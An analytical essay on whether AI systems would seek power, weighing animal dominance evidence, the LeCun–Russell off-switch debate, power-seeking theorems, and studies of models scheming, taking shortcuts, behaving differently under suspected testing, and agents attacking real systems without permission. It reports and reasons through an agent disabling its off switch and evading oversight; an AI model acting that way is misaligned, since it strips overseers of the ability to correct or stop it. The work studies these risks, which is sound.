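The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is the closest thing here to a test for a dominance drive. A model with a drive to gain control for its own sake should sometimes have taken a shortcut that was permitted but served no other purpose. Models did this once in 210 trials, compared with 17 times when the shortcut helped. The result fits instrumental power-seeking much better than a dominance drive, although some of the shortcuts, such as leaving hidden notes for a later session, give a model little power over anyone.

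In Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, models' behavior depended only slightly on whether breaking the rules would achieve anything, a smaller effect than in *Instrumental Choices*. They suggest that models respond more to prominent features of the story than to consequences, but acknowledge that their cues about consequences were subtle. The agent in *Instrumental Choices* could use its tools to check whether the shortcut worked, which may explain the difference.

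Threats did not have a consistent effect either. Azarm and colleagues told some models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 per cent of the tests. The initial estimate of power-seeking was 1 per cent with this threat alone and 2 per cent without it. Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat, but by going back to fix tasks it had failed and openly stating why.

Prompts can matter more than any of this. *SchemeArena* (2026) measured scheming, or covertly working against the people in charge. When the prompt gave a model an explicit long-term goal, scheming rates reached 74 to 81 per cent. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model of known size, had the highest rate, slightly above a version four times its size. But a March 2026 study by Mia Hopman, Jannes Elstner and others found rates near zero in realistic settings, according to Elstner's summary. Prompts the researchers designed to encourage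 agency could raise the rates sharply, but prompts taken from real products rarely did. A high rate therefore shows that a model can scheme under a particular prompt, but is a poor estimate of how often it does so in ordinary use.

Researchers may also exaggerate a tendency without meaning to. Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost no rule-breaking at first and had to adjust their scenarios until it appeared. If researchers keep adjusting a scenario that includes a shutdown threat until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat did not cause it. The team reduced this problem by testing each adjustment on random combinations of features and models.

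Power-seeking is harder to measure in models that recognise a test, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 trials in which a model clearly mentioned being tested, and it took the shortcut in just one of them. Järviniemi and colleagues saw this much more often in the Claude 4.5 models, especially when goals conflicted. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it, so a low rate of power-seeking is less reassuring in a capable model than in one that cannot recognise a test.

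### Do smarter agents pursue goals more consistently?

An agent that gathers power as a means to a goal has to pursue that goal long enough to benefit. If greater intelligence made behaviour less consistent, it might make sustained power-seeking less likely. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed this in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* and tested it with a survey. He asked people to rank animals, humans, organisations and machine-learning models by intelligence and, separately, by coherence, meaning how far their behaviour serves consistent goals. Respondents judged the smarter entities to be less coherent.

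The survey measured opinions, and according to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein sent it to friends, so the respondents may have shared assumptions. We also more easily see a single purpose in an animal we know little about. For example, an ant looks wholly devoted to its colony, but we know too much about other people to see them as having a single purpose.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with experiments. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split the errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. A model that always deletes the same file by mistake has bias, and one that fails in a different way each time has variance. Their measure of incoherence is the share of error due to variance:

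incoherence = variance / (bias + variance)

The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size varied between experiments, so the results do not support a general rule that smarter models are less coherent.

A high incoherence score need not be reassuring. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its incoherence is over 99 per cent, but it makes hardly any errors. A rock, by contrast, is perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. The measure also ignores the consequences of errors. A model that fails in a hundred different ways could still gain access it should not have in several of them. *Notes on the hot mess theory* argues that we should worry more about a system's influence than about its coherence.

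### Real incidents and the question of a drive

In 2026, cybersecurity tests of AI models led to incidents outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate case, in which agents under test took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026), AISI examined why one model, Claude Mythos 5, pursued a supply-chain attack, an attempt to reach targets through software they rely on.

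This behavior can be explained without a dominance drive. The models had tasks that involved attacking computer systems, and an agent whose only goal is to finish such a task has a reason to break into any system that blocks it. The agents trained by Rachum and colleagues took control because it raised their scores, not for its own sake.

Still, a model may have a drive for power even when its task is enough to explain its behavior. What it does after finishing the task would be better evidence. If it usually gives up access it no longer needs, it probably took the access for the task. Keeping the access, or gaining more even when this lowers its score, would strengthen the case for a drive, but researchers would still have to rule out simpler explanations, such as the confusion over assignments that made Gemini 2.5 Pro appear to seek power.

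## What the animal evidence implies for artificial agents

Zador and LeCun's case that AI will not try to take over has four steps:

1. The drive to dominate varies independently of intelligence.
2. Where animals have the drive, natural selection put it there. LeCun later added that it did so because they live in societies.
3. AI systems do not evolve by natural selection.
4. AI systems will therefore not try to dominate people, however intelligent they become.

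The first step, that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, fits the evidence from macaques and guppies fairly well, although nobody has properly tested for a correlation across many species. Many people who fear an AI takeover accept it too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a similar idea the orthogonality thesis: an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. As Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom treats it as a reason for worry, because a very intelligent machine need not be kind or want anything that people want.

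The second step is partly right, because natural selection did shape animals' drives. But knifefish, octopuses and solitary primates compete by force without living in societies, so we cannot assume that an AI system is harmless just because it works alone.

The subtitle of the Scientific American essay moves from the third step to the fourth: AI never needed to evolve, "so it didn’t develop the survival instinct" that leads to dominance. This does not follow, even if evolution always produces such an instinct, because something else might produce one too. Birds can fly because they evolved wings, but aeroplanes fly without having evolved. Zador and LeCun's argument also relies on the unstated assumption that an agent seeks control only if it has a drive for control. Stuart Russell attacked that assumption.

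### The coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument among researchers in the comments after LeCun shared the essay on Facebook. Russell described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. However small the chance that the robot will be switched off, its best plan includes pressing the button. Russell pointed out that this robot has no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct.

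Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person will switch the robot off before it gets the coffee. If the robot does nothing, its expected value is 0.99. If it first disables the off switch, and doing so reduces the value by c, its expected value is 1 − c. Disabling the switch is therefore the better choice for the robot whenever c is less than 0.01. In Russell's version c is zero, so even a one-in-a-million chance of being switched off would be reason enough to disable the switch.

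Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they will retaliate. Suppose the robot's attempt fails with probability q, and people always switch it off after a failure. The robot now expects 1 − q − c, so a 1 per cent threat of being switched off does not justify a 2 per cent risk of failure. This is a good objection, and a stag backs down from a stronger rival for a similar reason. But it depends on people being able to stop the robot. If a more capable robot could reduce the risk of failure to 0.1 per cent, disabling the switch would again be worthwhile as long as c was below 0.009. Greater intelligence can thus lead an agent to seek more control even when its goal stays the same.

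Zador added that an all-powerful robot would not need to hurt anyone, since it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

One of LeCun's answers was that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a single cup, but many useful tasks never end. Suppose the robot has to bring one cup a day for a year, and each day there is a 1 per cent chance that someone switches it off for good before it delivers. It can expect to deliver about 96 cups if it leaves the switch alone, and all 365 if it disables the switch. Disabling the switch therefore gains nearly 270 cups, compared with a hundredth of a cup in the first example.

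His main answer was that designers would include safeguards. He wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and compared this to building cars without brakes. In the example, a safeguard could be a penalty for interfering with the switch. A penalty of 0.05 would easily deter the robot that fetches one cup, but not the one that works all year.

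Designers could make the penalty enormous, but they would still have to define interference. A robot that loses points for touching the switch might lock the door to the room or persuade its owner to go out. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many such caveats to write them all into the objective.

LeCun also argued that people can correct a machine's objective when problems appear. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his own point, because a capable company had given a powerful system the wrong objective. The example supports both of them, since Facebook made the mistake and then corrected it. However, Facebook's software had no way to resist the correction. An agent that plans ahead might resist, because it would be less likely to achieve its current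 goal if that goal were changed.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, concluded that the main question was whether people can give machines the right values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success but Russell was not, a disagreement that evidence about elephants and orangutans cannot settle.

### The orangutan objection

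LeCun used orangutans in the 2019 debate for a different purpose than in the essay. He claimed that instrumental goals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", and asked how else one could explain the lack of domination among non-social animals such as orangutans. He seems to reason that control would help an orangutan get food and mates, so an intelligent orangutan would seek control if instrumental goals were strong.

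Male orangutans do dominate others, and females displace each other at fig trees. But even if LeCun were right that orangutans don't seek dominance, their circumstances could explain it. The coffee example suggests that control is worth seeking when it brings a large gain for little effort or risk, and orangutans usually have little to gain from control and would need to take on a lot of effort or risk to get it.

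A female orangutan's appetite is limited, so if she can eat her fill in one fig tree, she gains little today from controlling ten. Chasing rivals away takes energy, and a bite can become infected. If a rival would eat 5 per cent of her food, and driving the rival away would use as much energy as she gets from 10 per cent of it, she does better to put up with the rival. Orangutans also live far apart, so a female meets few rivals.

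A perfectly rational orangutan with no dominance drive would therefore seldom seek control, but this would not show that instrumental goals are weak.

LeCun may still be right that hardwired drives are stronger in most animals. An animal can pursue something as a means only if it understands how that thing leads to the end, and most animals probably plan poorly. Natural selection made food, sex and perhaps winning rewarding in themselves, so animals can pursue them without this understanding. But a machine that plans well can pursue things as means.

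An artificial agent may also lack the orangutan's other limits. At the start of the debate, Elliot Olds gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible in the stock market. Such a system would never have enough money, would face many competitors and could not be injured in a fight. Designers could instead give machines limited goals, such as fetching one cup of coffee. This would reduce the incentive to seek control but not remove it, since even the coffee robot gains 0.01 by disabling its off switch.

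### What the theorems establish

Russell chose his example to make a point, so it cannot show how common such incentives are. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to work out mathematically how common they are. They cite Zador and LeCun's essay as an example of the view that fears of power-seeking AI come from treating AI as if it were human.

Turner and colleagues used a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a fixed set of states by choosing actions, and a reward function gives each state a score. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible total score. They asked which actions would be optimal under most reward functions, without assuming any particular goal.

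Suppose a robot can go left, where someone switches it off for good, or right, where it can settle in either of two rooms. It cares only about which of these three states it ends up in, and it does not value survival for its own sake. There are six ways to assign the values 3, 2 and 1 to the three states. The best state is one of the two rooms in four of the six, so going right is optimal for two thirds of these goals. With 99 rooms, going right would be optimal for 99 per cent.

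Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power as, roughly, the average score it could achieve across many goals. If each state has a random value between 0 and 1, being switched off is worth 1/2 on average, while a choice between two rooms is worth 2/3. They proved more general versions of these results and applied one to the video game Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

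The theorems make demanding assumptions. The agent must always act optimally, in a world with a finite number of states that it can observe completely. It must also give weight to later rewards, because an agent that considers only its next step is no more likely to go right than left. "Most" reward functions means most ways of shuffling the values among the states, which is not how developers choose goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they do not yet understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others.

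*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results to agents that are not optimal, as long as changing their settings can direct them towards different outcomes. It predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems tell us little about what an agent will do. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland had ten states and the robot's alternative still had two rooms, the best state would be in Dreamland for 83 per cent of goals. By that reasoning, developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. This seems absurd, because a sensible agent would see that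 the ten states are much the same. But if so, counting states, as the original result did, is a poor guide to behaviour.

This objection to using the theorems for prediction is convincing, but it does not affect Russell's example, in which we know the robot's goal and do not need to count anything.

Thorstad also distinguishes between finding power useful and being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad could use money to achieve many goals but would not rob a bank to get it, even if escape were certain, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without wanting to wipe out every competitor. An argument that AI systems would cause a catastrophe therefore has to show that they would value power enough to override their other goals, or that those goals would not protect people.

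Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. In a one-off decision between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, it is slightly more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option has a certain result and the other two each depend on a coin toss. If the strengths of the agent's desires follow a bell curve, Gallow's formula implies that it chooses the certain option 37 per cent of the time and each of the others 32 per cent. Gallow also finds that the agent is biased towards having more choices later and towards keeping its present desires, which fits the worry that an agent would resist correction. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources.

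Gallow and Turner reach different results partly because Gallow's agent can care how an outcome comes about. Russell's robot cares only about coffee, so a gain of 0.01 determines its choice. If it also had random preferences about pressing buttons, these would usually far outweigh the 0.01 and determine its choice instead. Real AI systems are probably somewhere between these two cases, depending on their training.

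Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim that most agents would seek power. Tarsney measures power by the range of outcomes an agent can bring about and how probable it can make them. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. But real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose.

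The proof compares two kinds of influence. Applied to ten possible outcomes, it gives these chances of a good result:

| Agent | Can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely | Can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes only one outcome | 100% | 92% |
| Likes only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

The first agent is better off ruling out an outcome, and the second is better off promoting one. We cannot tell which position is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goals.

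Near-absolute power is an exception, because it would help with almost any goal. Tarsney concludes that the theory is more useful for predicting agents that have a real chance of gaining such power, and less useful where many parties limit each other's power. Power also need not come at others' expense. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept anyone's suggestion, each has complete control over the toppings. They become rivals only if they want different toppings and refuse to give way.

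The theorems support Russell's claim that an agent can have reason to seek power without a drive for it. They do not show how likely a particular AI system is to seek power.

### Selection and imitation

A machine could also acquire something like an animal's drive for dominance. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will act on AI systems. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better, and offspring inherit their parents' traits. AI systems differ, some are more successful, and developers copy and modify the successful ones. Hendrycks therefore expects selfish and domineering systems to spread.

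Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dogs meet the same conditions. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by choosing which ones reproduce, and they often kill dogs that attack people. AI companies similarly decide which systems to develop and release, and they have reason to reject those that seem selfish or deceitful. The evolution of AI also differs from natural selection because developers plan ahead, borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes replace whole designs at once.

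Boudry and Friederich don't think domestication guarantees safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might want AI systems that are good at killing. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human control.

One objection is that an AI system might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is fair, but selection can also favour the wrong trait by accident, without any deception. If developers keep the agents that finish the most tasks, they may favour agents that push past obstacles, including those that people put there for good reason.

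Training can also turn a means into an end. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. If an AI system usually had to gain access or resources before it earned a reward, it might come to value them for their own sake. Natural selection may have produced a dominance drive in some animals in much the same way, because winning contests usually led to food or mates. Thorstad doubts that a language model with broad training would make such a crude mistake, and notes that many known cases involve very simple systems.

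Artificial agents could also come to seek dominance through imitation. Language models learn from text written by people, whose motives did evolve, so a model could learn to act ambitiously, compete for status or fear death without having evolved itself. Training could then give a machine the "alpha-male psychology" that Pinker thought people were projecting onto it. This could happen without anyone hardwiring the desire to dominate, which LeCun assumed would be necessary, because developers do not choose each thing a model learns from text.

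Human writing also contains many objections to domination. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, the model refused, saying this would cause unnecessary harm. The answer shows that the model has learned the moral objection. It is weaker evidence of how an agent would behave if it had the power to act, because people also break rules they can recite.

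### Rank and control of the environment

All of these arguments concern control, but most of the animal evidence concerns rank among members of one species. An animal can control its surroundings without seeking rank over the other animals there. A beaver that dams a stream may flood the burrows of other animals, but it isn't trying to dominate them.

Humans have done this on a far larger scale. Boudry and Friederich report that people and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the weight of all mammals. They attribute this to intelligence, particularly the collective intelligence of human societies. Russell calls the corresponding worry about AI the "gorilla problem", because the survival of gorillas now depends on what a more intelligent relative decides.

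People clear orangutans' forests for timber and farmland, not to outrank them. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to a book about superintelligence, says of a machine with strange goals that the issue is "not malice, but indifference". Finding that intelligent species have relaxed hierarchies would not answer this worry, because a society without ranks could still destroy other animals' habitat.

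However, humans are only one species, and our control over other species also depends on our hands, language and numbers. The human case shows that intelligence can help a species gain control without a drive to dominate others, but not that it usually does.

John Wentworth's *Three Notions of "Power"* also separates dominance from other kinds of power. One example is Benjamin Jesty, an English farmer who infected his wife and children with cowpox in 1774 to protect them from smallpox. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year. The king had authority and wealth but lacked the knowledge that gave Jesty the power to protect his family.

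Wentworth suggests that dominance is a simple evolved way for animals of limited intelligence to avoid damaging fights, and that more capable agents would rely less on it. Some readers disagreed, arguing that law, taxes and defence all depend on the threat of force. Even if Wentworth is right, people could still lose control, because a machine that held the knowledge or resources they needed would have leverage over them without threatening anyone.

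A related debate in 2026 was about whether people who worry about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in many settings, presidents and dictators are by definition among the most intelligent people. But if it means skill at abstract reasoning, many of the most intelligent people have little power. Human power depends heavily on getting others to cooperate through trust and authority. This fits the modest correlation between intelligence and leadership in people.

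Critics replied that the effect on groups can be large even when the correlation among individuals is modest. A lone human in a forest has little advantage over a chimpanzee, but human societies can decide whether the forest remains. AI systems might cooperate even more closely than people do, because they can be copied and can share what they have learned.

Zador and LeCun define intelligence to include skill in pursuing a goal, so a more intelligent agent should be better at gaining control whenever control helps it achieve its goal. Such an agent could be harmful even if they are right that intelligence does not create the goal.

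In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun compares future AI systems to research assistants who may be better at science than their supervisor, and says "we will still be their boss". Brilliant people often work for less brilliant ones, but an employer pays its staff, can dismiss them and has the law on its side. People would need comparable leverage over AI systems to stay in charge, and might lose it if they came to depend on those systems for most of their work.

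### How far the animal evidence reaches

Even as evidence about drives, the animal studies support only weak conclusions about machines, partly because intelligence has evolved independently only a few times. Suppose that apes, elephants, corvids, dolphins and cephalopods were five independent cases and that none had a strong dominance drive, which would favour Zador and LeCun more than the real evidence does. The true rate at which intelligent lineages evolve such a drive could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The same shortage of cases weakens any argument that a strict hierarchy among ravens or chimpanzees makes power-seeking AI likely.

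The animals studied also span a narrow range of intelligence. Guppies and chimpanzees differ greatly, but neither can write software or plan how to use control of a power station. Some effects of intelligence may appear only once an agent can make such plans. Comparing every species of monkey would have given a biologist little reason to predict cities, and a comparison that ends with apes may be just as poor a guide to machines that can plan better than people.

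The animals' goals also differ from those a machine might have. All of the animals need food and shelter, grow tired and eventually die, which limits how much they gain from control. An AI system might have a goal that it can never satisfy and be able to work on it without rest. But it might also have a much narrower goal than any animal, one that doesn't depend on what happens after the task is finished. LeCun argued in the 2019 debate that machines will be easier to control than people because developers can change a machine's objective directly. Breeders can't do this with dogs, but an AI system might be able to work out what its developers are selecting for and behave accordingly, which a dog cannot do.
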